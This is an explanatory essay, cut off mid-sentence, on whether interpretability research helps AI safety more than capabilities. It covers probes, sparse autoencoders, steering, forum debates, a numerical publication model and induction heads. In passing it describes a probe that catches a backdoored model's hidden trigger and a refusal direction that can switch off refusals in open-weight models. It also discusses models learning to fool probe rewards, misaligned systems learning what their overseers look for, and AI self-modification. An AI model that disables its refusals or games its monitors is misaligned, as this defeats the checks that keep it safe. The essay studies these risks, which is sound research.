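# Can interpretability research be kept apart from making AI more capable?

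## What interpretability research is and how it could improve models

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model and why the model produces its outputs. Its mechanistic branch tries to identify the parts of a network and the computations they carry out. Academics, start-ups and the frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) work on it, and many give safety as their reason. Anthropic's interpretability team says on its site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that it aims to understand models in order to plan for a future of safe AI.

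Understanding how a machine works can also help people improve it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by nearly thirty researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) expect the field to bring better monitoring and control of AI systems, as well as more efficient architectures and better training procedures.

### How a language model comes to work

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) comes next. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random, so the first predictions are random too. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually followed, and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error. It then calculates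 the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight were moved slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more text.

Developers usually then train the model further on the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a reward, and training changes the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from human raters, an automatic check such as running code, or another model.

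A network's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, change with each input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes a long list of activations, computes something from it and adds the result to the numbers already there. Many interpretability tools read or alter this running total.

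Developers choose a model's architecture, data and training method, but the computations it performs emerge in training rather than being written by anyone. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Looking at single artificial neurons helps only a little in understanding these computations, because most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have had more success with patterns across many neurons. They call such a pattern a feature when it corresponds to a recognisable concept.

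### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects labeled examples, such as statements marked true or false, records the model's activations for each, and fits a formula that predicts the label. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It computes *w · h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and converts the result into a probability.

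Probes take little compute, but people easily read too much into them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it. This may not matter when the probe is used only for detection. The survey describes a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model with a planted fault that was harmless until a trigger appeared in the input. A simple linear probe distinguished inputs with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

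A probe needs a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, many of which people can label afterwards. It learns a large dictionary of features, *D*, and for each input a set of amounts, *z*, such that *Dz* comes close to the original activations *h*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, which pushes most of the amounts to zero. λ sets the balance between them. A person or another AI model then names a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts.

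Rewriting a model's activations with an autoencoder loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which Gao and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers still use the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describe it as a valuable tool.

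Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its activations while it runs. The new activations are *h + αv*, where *h* is the original activations, *v* is a direction that represents some behaviour, and *α* sets the strength. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that advises a patient to go to hospital after fainting, then backs down when the patient blames stress. To correct this, a researcher records activations on examples of standing by an assessment and on examples of giving way, takes the average difference, and adds it at every step of the answer. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

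Steering also helps check probes, since a direction that changes behaviour must have some causal role. But a steering direction that works on one set of examples often works less well on a related task, and according to the survey, a plain written instruction often does better than methods that work on the model's internals.

### Why the border between safety and capabilities is in dispute

Capabilities are what a model can do, such as coding or reasoning, regardless of its goals or safety. Safety concerns how likely a model is to cause serious harm, either through its own actions or through misuse. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capability externality" for a gain in capabilities that results from research with another purpose, usually safety.

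Hendrycks and Mazeika ask the reader to imagine two new versions of a model that both score better on a safety test. The first is otherwise no more capable than before, while the second is more intelligent across the board. Only the first is clearly safer, because greater intelligence can also be used destructively. They therefore want safety researchers to measure how their methods affect general capabilities too, and to show that safety improved by more than it would have anyway. This is a form of differential progress, which means advancing protective technology faster than the technology that creates the risk.

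People often confuse dual use with capability externalities, a related idea. A result is dual-use if it can serve both a protective and a risky purpose, whether or not it makes any model more capable. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in the activations of chat models that strongly influences whether they refuse a request. A developer can use this direction to study refusals and strengthen them. Someone else can use it to switch off refusals in an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and study. Switching off refusals doesn't give the model new capabilities, so the result is dual-use without a capability externality.

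Reducing hallucinations is harder to classify as a safety improvement or a capability improvement. A hallucination is a plausible statement that the model has made up, such as a court case that never happened. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs, mentions in its point about improving safeguards that hallucinations have become less common. Goodfire's *Large Language Models*, a sales page from a company that builds interpretability tools, presents the same kind of improvement as a model upgrade, advertising a cut in hallucinations as large as the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

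Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish three ways a model can become more truthful. It can be right more often (accuracy), express confidence that matches how often it is right (calibration), or assert only what it internally represents as true (honesty). They say that improving accuracy plainly advances general capabilities, so researchers who want a clear gain in safety should work on calibration and honesty.

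That helps, but it doesn't settle much in practice. A drop in the rate of false statements could come from any of the three. A model that signals when its answers are uncertain is also worth more to a law firm, even if its legal knowledge hasn't improved. Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition of capabilities is based on accuracy, decision-making and reasoning in typical tasks, so it mostly excludes this improvement, though a customer choosing between two products might well count it.

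### One probe, four uses

The effects of an interpretability tool depend heavily on how people use it, as a probe for made-up answers shows. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that detects invented names, dates and citations. They had language models write long, detailed answers, then used a second model with web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or not. They trained probes to predict those labels from the first model's activations.

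On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen invented item higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A version that also trained small add-ons to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, a method that takes more compute because it samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. The labels were imperfect. When the team planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught about 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged items.

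*Detection Without Correction* (2026), however, finds that simple measures of a model's confidence in its own output detect hallucinations better than such probes do in every model above 410 million parameters. The probe's advantage is that it can give a signal before the model has written a single word. Steering along the probe's direction did not correct a single hallucination in any of seven models.

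A company with a probe that works well enough could use it to warn people. The linear probe adds almost no computation and runs as the text appears, so a chat window could highlight a doubtful citation, or the system could decline to answer. The user benefits most from this, and the model's weights don't change.

The company could also use the probe to audit a model before release, by running it on thousands of test questions and comparing the results with those for the previous model. Amodei hopes for a much broader "brain scan" that would find tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. The public benefits if a bad result delays a release, and the developer also learns which faults to fix. Probes alone are weak grounds for approving a model, however. Barez and colleagues endorse them for early detection and triage but advise against judging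 safety on their results.

The probe could instead supply the reward in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make a Google model hallucinate less. This is training on interpretability, which means using information from a model's internals to decide what the model learns. If the improvement is real, the developer and its users get a better model. The risk is that the model learns to produce activations that satisfy the probe while still making things up, in which case the developer can no longer rely on the probe to detect hallucinations. To find out whether this has happened, developers need a held-out test, which is kept out of training so that the model isn't shaped to pass it.

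Finally, the company could sell the probe. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico, a platform for understanding and debugging models. Investors see a market for this work, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the company is valued at $1.25 billion. Amodei writes that Anthropic will also try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where explaining decisions is particularly valuable. In mortgage lending, for example, the law requires an explanation. Buyers may want a safer model, a more capable one or both.

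### Four routes from understanding to improvement

The probe improves a model mostly through its training. Sharkey and colleagues devote a section of their review to how mechanistic understanding could make models more useful, and most of the ways they describe fall into four categories.

One way interpretability research could improve models is by suggesting new architectures. If researchers can break a trained network down into its working parts, engineers can design components that learn the useful structures more easily. Some architecture designers have already used hints of this kind.

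Better training is the broadest of the four. Researchers can trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it, then choose data that builds the skills they want. They can also watch skills form. When induction heads, small mechanisms that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, appear during training, the loss drops and the model gets better at learning from examples in the prompt. Knowing which components matter for a task may also let developers adjust only those, at lower cost. Goodfire's funding announcement, *our series b*, contrasts this with what the company regards as current practice, in which developers feed in data, watch the loss curves and mostly don't know why anything changes.

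Interpretability can also make a model cheaper to run. If some parts of the computation have no effect on the output, a developer who can identify them can skip them. When a small model is trained to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, interpretability may help by showing what the small model has failed to learn. None of this teaches a model anything new, but the savings can improve capabilities fairly directly, because a lab that halves the cost of each answer can afford twice as much reasoning for the same money.

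The last route is finding faults faster. In an example Amodei describes, a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. If a model got this wrong, a researcher who could see the steps would know whether it had failed to get from Dallas to Texas or from Texas to Austin. The two faults would probably need different repairs. Without seeing the steps, a developer has to guess the cause, retrain and test again.

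In early 2025 most of this was still a forecast. Sharkey and colleagues write mainly about what interpretability "could" do, and they acknowledge that developers still generally trained and debugged their models without using any knowledge of the inner workings. They also acknowledge that the field had produced few tools that made the most advanced systems safer in the real world. Outsiders can trace some of interpretability's contributions more easily than others. A new architecture usually comes with a paper that credits its sources, but when interpretability helps an engineer find a bug a few days sooner, there is almost no public record of it.

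This overlap raises three questions. Can researchers separate understanding from improvement by choosing methods or topics that help safety much more than capabilities? Does good safety research have to be funded by selling capable models? Should a lab publish findings about its models that would also help others build stronger ones?

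## The arguments about whether understanding and improving can be kept apart

Much of this argument took place in 2022 and 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Interpretability had very little record of improving models at the time, so people argued mostly from general claims about how science and engineering progress. Later work makes it possible to check some of those claims.

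### The one-tech-tree argument

In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart that shows which inventions a player needs before others become available. A participant in a 2023 forum debate used the term to argue that the science of neural networks has no separate branches for building powerful AI and for directing it safely. The argument has three premises:

1. People can make a powerful model safe only to the extent that they understand how it works.
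2. The same understanding helps them make the model more capable, to roughly the same extent.
3. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which insights will help safety more than capabilities.

So a tool too weak to improve capabilities is also too weak to improve safety much, and researchers can't avoid the problem by choosing their topics carefully.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, defends a version of this in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), the transcript of a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of the field. Bushnaq sets a very high standard for understanding a language model, which is that researchers can write a reasonably good one themselves as an ordinary program, without training it. He thought almost all interpretability work published by then fell far short of this standard and had no practical use.

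Bushnaq expects researchers to succeed because networks generalise, meaning that they do well on inputs they never saw in training. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with that many parameters, fitted to the same text, would do terribly on anything new because it would work like a giant lookup table. GPT-3 can handle new text, so Bushnaq infers that it must run an algorithm much simpler than its parameter count suggests. He supports this with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that measures how complex a trained network is. If the parameters can move along a line without making the fit any worse, the solution is as simple as one with one parameter fewer, or two fewer if they can move across a plane, and so on. Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but replied that a short description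 isn't necessarily one that people can understand.

Bushnaq accepts that parts of such a description would probably help capabilities, just as quantum mechanics led to both lasers and atomic bombs. In the debate, he was deliberately vague about how to find the algorithm because he thought the details could be dangerous. He still considers the gamble worthwhile. Engineers can build a new billion-dollar machine that works the first time because they have solid theories of the materials and forces involved, and he sees no way to get a very intelligent AI right the first time without a similar theory.

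Segerie thinks interpretability would help capabilities more than safety. If engineers had GPT-4 as readable code, they could optimise it one module at a time. The safety benefit is less direct, because knowing what a function does doesn't show whether it is dangerous. His example is a function that activates when the model sees a gun. That function could serve self-defence or an attack.

The premise that safety requires deep understanding is the easiest to challenge. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe for hidden triggers worked without any account of how the model processed them. A developer could use a probe like this to catch a sabotaged model, but it would be little help in building a stronger one. Bushnaq doubts that looking for correlates of deception will still work once AI systems are much smarter, because nobody has a theory that predicts when it will fail. If future safety work needs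 only detection, weak tools can help safety long before they help capabilities, but they probably can't if it needs an exact account of the model's algorithm.

The comparison with physics also leaves out how hard it was to apply the theory. Lasers and bombs share a theory, but each needed its own engineering, and the bomb also needed rare materials and a huge industrial project that governments could control. Interpretability findings face less of a barrier, since a frontier lab that learns something useful already has the chips and engineers to apply it.

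Some people think understanding AI and improving it are linked by definition. One person replying to a LessWrong post by Nate Soares argues that the power to steer an AI system is itself a powerful capability. This is true if "capability" covers everything that makes a model more useful to its owner. If it covers only the tasks a model can do, better steering doesn't necessarily add to it, because a model can follow instructions more reliably without learning to do anything new.

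### Soares's argument that success brings the danger

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, accepts much of the one-tech-tree view but thinks the risk depends on how far the field has progressed. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guesses that the field isn't yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thinks it needs to grow and that secrecy would hinder this. But if it ever succeeds enough to make a real difference to safety, he expects it to come across serious capability improvements first. He concludes that researchers can mostly work in the open for now and should move to private work before that point.

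He considers it much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research than to stop them publishing interpretability research. For interpretability, he would like a network of researchers from different organisations who share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

The order of events matters most here, and Soares is guessing at it. If useful warnings came before useful improvements, the field could do a lot of good before it had to close. His plan also needs someone to notice the dangerous stage before the field reaches it, which is hard because the importance of a result often becomes clear only after it is public and others have built on it.

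The dangerous stage could also arrive without any breakthrough in interpretability. Developers have found many improvements by changing an architecture and seeing whether the model gets better. One reply to Soares passes on a point from a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that each of these trials costs more as models get bigger. This gives developers more reason to look for ideas elsewhere, including in interpretability. A finding that wasn't worth using when experiments were cheap may become worth using as they get more expensive.

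Events since 2023 partly fit Soares's timetable. Prasad and colleagues used a probe reward to reduce hallucinations, which shows that interpretability can now change what a model learns in ways that customers want. But this improvement is much smaller than the jump in capabilities that Soares worried about.

### The defender's advantage

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that most interpretability work favours safety. Hobbhahn borrows the idea from biosecurity, where researchers ask whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Better walls mostly help defenders, while knowledge of how to make viruses deadlier mostly helps attackers. A laboratory that makes a more dangerous virus in order to develop a vaccine may end up with the virus and no vaccine. Developing a vaccine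 against a whole family of viruses is much less risky because it doesn't require creating a new threat.

Hobbhahn gives six reasons to think interpretability is more like the broad vaccine:

- Developers can act on what a tool reveals immediately, for example by shutting down a dangerous model, while improving the model takes further work.
- Researchers can usually study models of any ability, so they don't have to build more capable ones first.
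- They can use the tools during training, before anyone deploys the model.
- Lessons from one kind of network often carry over to others.
- If people automate the tools, they could use them quickly when a new model appears, though he is unsure how realistic this is.
- Safety probably can't do without understanding, while capabilities can.

Several of these arguments show only that the research is safe to carry out. Someone can study a small model without deploying it and still publish a result that helps others train a large one. The case for a defender's advantage therefore rests mostly on the claims that improving a model takes work beyond understanding it, and that researchers working on capabilities don't need to understand models because they can try things and keep whatever raises the score.

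Both arguments are plausible, but neither guarantees that understanding and improving can be kept apart. The extra work may be small for a lab with thousands of engineers and strong commercial reasons to do it. Safety takes extra work too, since a warning that a model is deceptive doesn't repair the model, and a company may be reluctant to shut down a profitable product. Understanding can also be very useful to capabilities researchers without being necessary. Habryka points out that trial and error is getting more expensive, and that makes understanding more valuable to them.

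Hobbhahn himself thinks the advantage is clearer for general methods than for a detailed account of one phenomenon, which may have almost none. He expects the advantage to disappear when researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but not well enough to know why it improved. His example is scaling laws, the formulas that predict how performance rises with model size, data and computing power.

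He was also slightly worried about Neel Nanda's study of grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples later learns, sometimes suddenly, to solve new ones. He thought someone might use the study's explanation to make models generalise sooner, and so learn faster. Nanda replied that he had studied toy models far from the frontier, and that any effect on capabilities would be indirect and very hard to predict. Both men thought the study did more good than harm.

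Another commenter pointed out that future AI systems will probably train on much of the internet, including descriptions of the tools that people plan to use on them. A misaligned system could then know what its overseers look for. The comparison with vaccines leaves out this problem because viruses can't learn from published research, so publication may hurt defenders more in AI than in biology.

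### Does research have to aim at performance?

Some participants in the 2023 debates saw little need for special caution about interpretability. They argued that many skilled people work directly on making models better and most of their ideas fail, so someone who isn't trying to improve performance is unlikely to do so by accident. They thought researchers should feel free to publish a result unless it clearly helps capabilities.

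The history up to 2023 mostly supports this. The few exceptions include the Hungry Hungry Hippos architecture, whose designers drew on an interpretability finding. Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, looks for others in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023). He cites Google DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which identified a new pattern in how model size should grow with computing power and led to a model that beat its competitors. This is weak evidence about interpretability, because the Chinchilla team was trying to improve performance and compared the results of many training runs without needing to look inside a model.

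The field as a whole can also pose a considerable risk even if each paper is unlikely to make AI more capable. If one paper in a thousand leads to a major improvement, nearly every researcher can truthfully say that their own work was harmless, but a large enough field will still produce the improvement. Research can lead to uses that the researchers didn't intend, as the discovery of nuclear fission led to the atomic bomb.

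Part of the field now aims to improve models. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example, and measuring progress by whether the tools make training produce the desired results. In its example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. The company wants to let a developer keep the maths skill and reject the slang. It expects the same approach to make models better aligned and able to learn from less data. The claim that untargeted research rarely improves performance doesn't apply to this work, though it may well be true.

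Mckernon thinks commercial interest also complicates the advice to stay away from interpretability. If cautious researchers leave, companies will probably continue the work with less care about what they release. But he suspects that commercially minded researchers already far outnumber the safety-minded ones. If so, a few departures would make little difference to the field, and the people who left might do more good elsewhere.

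### Separating the two by measurement

Dan Hendrycks, one of the two researchers who proposed measuring capability externalities, thinks general arguments can't settle the matter, because ideas that seem inseparable in theory may be separable in practice. In his view, if a method makes a model better on a safety goal, such as finding hidden triggers, but no more accurate across ordinary tasks, it has separated safety from capabilities. He is also wary of researchers who rely only on their own judgement about the balance between the two, because intuition is often wrong in deep learning.

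For finished methods, this is a good answer to the claim that nobody can tell which work favours safety, because someone can train a model with and without the method and compare the scores. The comparison is less useful for explanations. A paper on how models store facts changes no model, so there is nothing to score when it comes out. If another team uses it two years later to design a better architecture, the original test will have shown an externality of zero. Defenders of the one-tech-tree view are thinking of such delayed effects, while Hendrycks is thinking mainly of a method's immediate effects. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to, but a researcher deciding whether to start a project has to consider both kinds of effect.

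### Single insights or shared tools

Whether secrecy is sensible depends on how interpretability makes progress. Soares writes mostly about insights, which a small group can find and keep to itself. The commenter 1a3orn replied that this overlooks the software the field also produces for inspecting and steering models.

Software improves when many people use it. According to 1a3orn, cars and guns got better through thousands of small changes. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, improved because its users complained about it, corrected its documentation, added options and rewrote parts of it. Researchers can keep interpretability private without enormous harm if it is mainly a matter of finding one deep theory. But if it needs an excellent toolkit that every developer uses, secrecy would keep out most of the people who would find the toolkit's faults.

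He admits that good shared tools would probably increase capabilities. He would still prefer a world where, five years later, capabilities are six months further ahead but anyone can look inside their model fairly easily. He states this preference without estimating what effect the tools would have. He also accepts that the field produces both insights and tools.

Today's methods look more like his picture. A sparse autoencoder needs careful training, its features need labels, and other researchers have to check whether the labels mean anything. Outside checks have often shown that a tool did less than people first thought, and private tools would get fewer such checks. Bushnaq hopes for something closer to a single insight, a general way to translate a network into a simpler algorithm. If he is right, a few people could find it and decide whom to tell.

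Keeping research private also has drawbacks that don't depend on this distinction. New researchers and academics outside the trusted group can't learn from the work or correct it. Another reply to Soares warned that if only worried researchers hold back, the people who see no danger will build the fastest-developing systems. But a shared tool helps anyone who uses it, and 1a3orn expects developers to improve their models with it.

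### A numerical model of ratio and date

Under 1a3orn's preference, the world gets better tools, but dangerous AI arrives sooner. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows why people who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether to accept that trade.

Suppose capability work produces 100 units of progress a year and safety work produces 5. Capabilities become dangerous at 1,000 units, which takes ten years, and by then safety work has produced 50 units. Someone then publishes an interpretability paper that adds 0.5 units to each side. In the year it appears, capability work produces 100.5 units and safety work 5.5, so the ratio improves from 20:1 to about 18.3:1. But capability work now has only 999.5 other units to produce before capabilities become dangerous, so they become dangerous 0.005 years sooner, or a little under two days.

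The effect is easier to see if the field publishes twenty papers like this every year:

| | No papers | One paper | Twenty papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units in the first year | 100 | 100.5 | 110 |
| Safety units in the first year | 5 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Ratio of capability to safety | 20 to 1 | 18.3 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 |
| Years until dangerous capability | 10 | 9.995 | 9.09 |
| Safety units by that date | 50 | 50.5 | 136 |

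If handling dangerous AI takes 120 units of safety work, the effort succeeds only with the twenty papers a year. The papers make dangerous AI arrive about eleven months sooner, but more than enough safety work is done by then.

Now suppose safety also depends on a nine-and-a-half-year sequence of experiments, each of which has to wait for the one before. More papers and more researchers can't speed it up. The sequence finishes six months before the dangerous date without the papers, but about five months after it with them, even though the ratio is far better. Laws and international agreements may also take a certain number of years however much research there is.

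The model gives a simple rule for people who care only about how much safety work is done in time. A paper that adds *s* units to safety and *c* to capabilities changes the amount of safety work by the dangerous date by

*s* − (5/100)*c*

The second term is the safety work lost because the date comes sooner. The result is positive whenever *c* is less than twenty times *s*. By this standard, a paper could help capabilities nineteen times as much as safety and still be worth publishing, because the field already does so much more capabilities work than safety work. People who care mainly about time would reject any paper with a noticeable effect on capabilities.

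Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and includes slowing dangerous technologies in the idea. The paper in the model adds to safety but also speeds up the dangerous technology, so a general commitment to differential progress doesn't settle the case. Settling it requires knowing how much safety work a year of delay is worth, and nobody can measure either well enough to say. Real progress also isn't steady from year to year, and if each capability gain makes the next one easier, an early contribution brings the date forward by more than the table shows.

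### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

The model also assumes that the paper's contribution would otherwise not exist. Other people might have made the same discovery anyway, or might be unable to use it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to think about this by asking whether publishing a result helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its 2019 language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use the model to mass-produce fake text.

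They first consider whether an attacker would get the knowledge without the publication, through independent discovery or from other attackers. Then they consider whether the attacker could understand and apply it. Some results contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless without large investments and further expertise. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it themselves.

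Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same tests to defenders, and also ask whether more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Disclosing software flaws does well on these tests, since a company can often write a fix in weeks and send it to users automatically. Disclosing flaws in physical locks does worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing designs for uranium centrifuges would do worse still, because knowing how to build one doesn't help anyone build a better nuclear bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the wider benefits of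 open science, so this alone doesn't show that researchers should keep such work secret.

Their framework is mainly about deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to people who cause harm through carelessness or because they put other goals first. A developer that uses interpretability to build a more powerful model without making it safe fits this description. How much publishing a result helps such a developer depends heavily on whether it would have found the result independently. A frontier lab with a strong interpretability team might well have done so, so publication speeds it up only a little. A less advanced developer that can apply the result but couldn't have found it would gain more, and so would academics who want to examine models for safety.

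Who benefits also depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that nearly had it already, while finished code helps people with less expertise. 1a3orn's easy-to-use toolkit would therefore reach many more developers and outside auditors than Bushnaq's theory would.

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 can help defenders of closed models and attackers of open ones, because a fix can reach every user only if the model is closed. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, but nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

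The framework fits less well at a frontier lab. Attackers and defenders in computer security are usually different groups, so it makes sense to ask which of them a publication reaches. At a lab that trains and studies its own models, the same people may use a finding both to audit a model and to improve it, and the balance between these uses depends on what the lab chooses to do.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because someone else soon will. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. In the numerical model, a researcher can dismiss one paper because it moves the date by less than two days, but if everyone reasons this way, the date moves by eleven months. For a similar reason, they recommend judging a line of research by the work it is likely to lead to. One objection to OpenAI's caution was that GPT-2's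 text was hard to control, but other researchers soon began to solve that problem.

### Could interpretability help AI improve itself?

These arguments concern human developers, but an AI system could also use the tools. *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?*, a short forum post, describes how this might work. A model learns something useful during a task, for example from an experiment or a user's comments, then uses interpretability to work out which of its weights to change so that the lesson lasts, and changes them. The post suggests that future models may be better at this than people, because the work involves so much computation and will probably need to be automated anyway.

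Mckernon shares the worry and concludes that making AI understandable to humans is much safer than making it understandable to AI. He notes that OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2. A model that could explain its own neurons and also write good code might improve itself quickly. He also thinks it is safer to study a model's values than its plans, because knowing how a model plans could help make it plan better.

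An AI system can help build a stronger successor without interpretability, by writing training code, running experiments and keeping what works, as human developers do. Interpretability would matter most if it let a system make precise changes to itself without a long and expensive training run, but the tools are not close to allowing that. Goodfire says its techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours and alter small circuits, but that directing complex behaviour remains a distant goal. Its researchers don't yet know how to keep their tools accurate as a model's internal parts change during training.

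But Mckernon's distinction between tools for humans and tools for AI is hard to maintain. A large model has too many features for people to examine one by one, so researchers increasingly want AI agents to do it. Goodfire itself expects to rely on such agents, and bases much of its optimism about independent safety checks on how capable it thinks the agents will become.

In its essay, Goodfire responds to the worry about self-improvement by saying that it isn't trying to build superintelligence and doesn't need to. It wants to learn from models that already exceed human ability in one scientific field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also wants to speed up the development of alignment methods that could work on very powerful systems, because other companies seem to be racing towards general superintelligence.

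This explains what Goodfire intends, but the worry is mainly about what others could do with its methods, many of which the company expects to publish. Its plan for alignment also involves one of the steps that critics fear, which is letting an AI system choose what the next one learns. Goodfire imagines a language model, guided by written principles, that monitors what another model learns from each example and selects which lessons to keep. This could prevent many unwanted behaviours if the principles are good and the supervising model follows them.

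## Cases in which studying a model's internals led to better models

Most of the well-documented cases in language models involve attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In each case, researchers noticed something inside trained models, and they or others then changed a design and measured the result. An improvement found this way doesn't show that interpretability was necessary, because developers might have found it anyway by trial and error. Nobody can know for certain whether or how soon they would have, but what other teams were doing at the time is often a good clue.

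Each transformer layer has several attention heads that work side by side. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It scores each token in the text so far by comparing that token's key with the current token's query. A function called softmax then turns the scores *x* into weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(*xᵢ*) / (exp(*x₁*) + … + exp(*xₙ*))

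The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. When a token gets a large weight, researchers say the head attends to it.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, show how an induction head continues an earlier pattern, using the first Harry Potter book, whose opening paragraph mentions the Dursleys several times. The model reads the end of this name as two tokens, "urs" and "leys". Two attention heads in different layers work together to complete it:

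1. At the first mention, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The activations for "leys" now include the fact that "urs" came just before.
2. When "urs" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a token that came after "urs".
3. It attends to "leys" and makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

This works even on random sequences, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases. But after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads were worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter".

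Olsson's team at Anthropic gave safety as the reason for the work. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they removed an attention head. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, improved sharply in the same period. The team measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, which rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Removing the induction heads from small models took away much of the ability. The evidence for large models was weaker because it was mostly correlational.

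One of their experiments already changed the architecture. A one-layer model can't form a normal induction head, because an earlier layer has to record which token came before. The team therefore let each key include part of the previous token's key:

*k′ⱼ* = *s kⱼ* + (1 − *s*) *kⱼ₋₁*

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. The team made the change to test their explanation, but model designers could also adopt it.

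### How induction heads informed H3

Attention is expensive for long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size:

*xᵢ* = *A xᵢ₋₁* + *B uᵢ*
*yᵢ* = *C xᵢ* + *D uᵢ*

At each step, the model updates the summary *x* with the new input *u* and computes an output *y*, using matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* learned in training. The computation required grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

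To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave them two tests that they describe as inspired by the work on induction heads. In the induction task, a special marker appears in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then a letter, and has to give the matching number. The team trained small two-layer models on both tasks and measured their accuracy:

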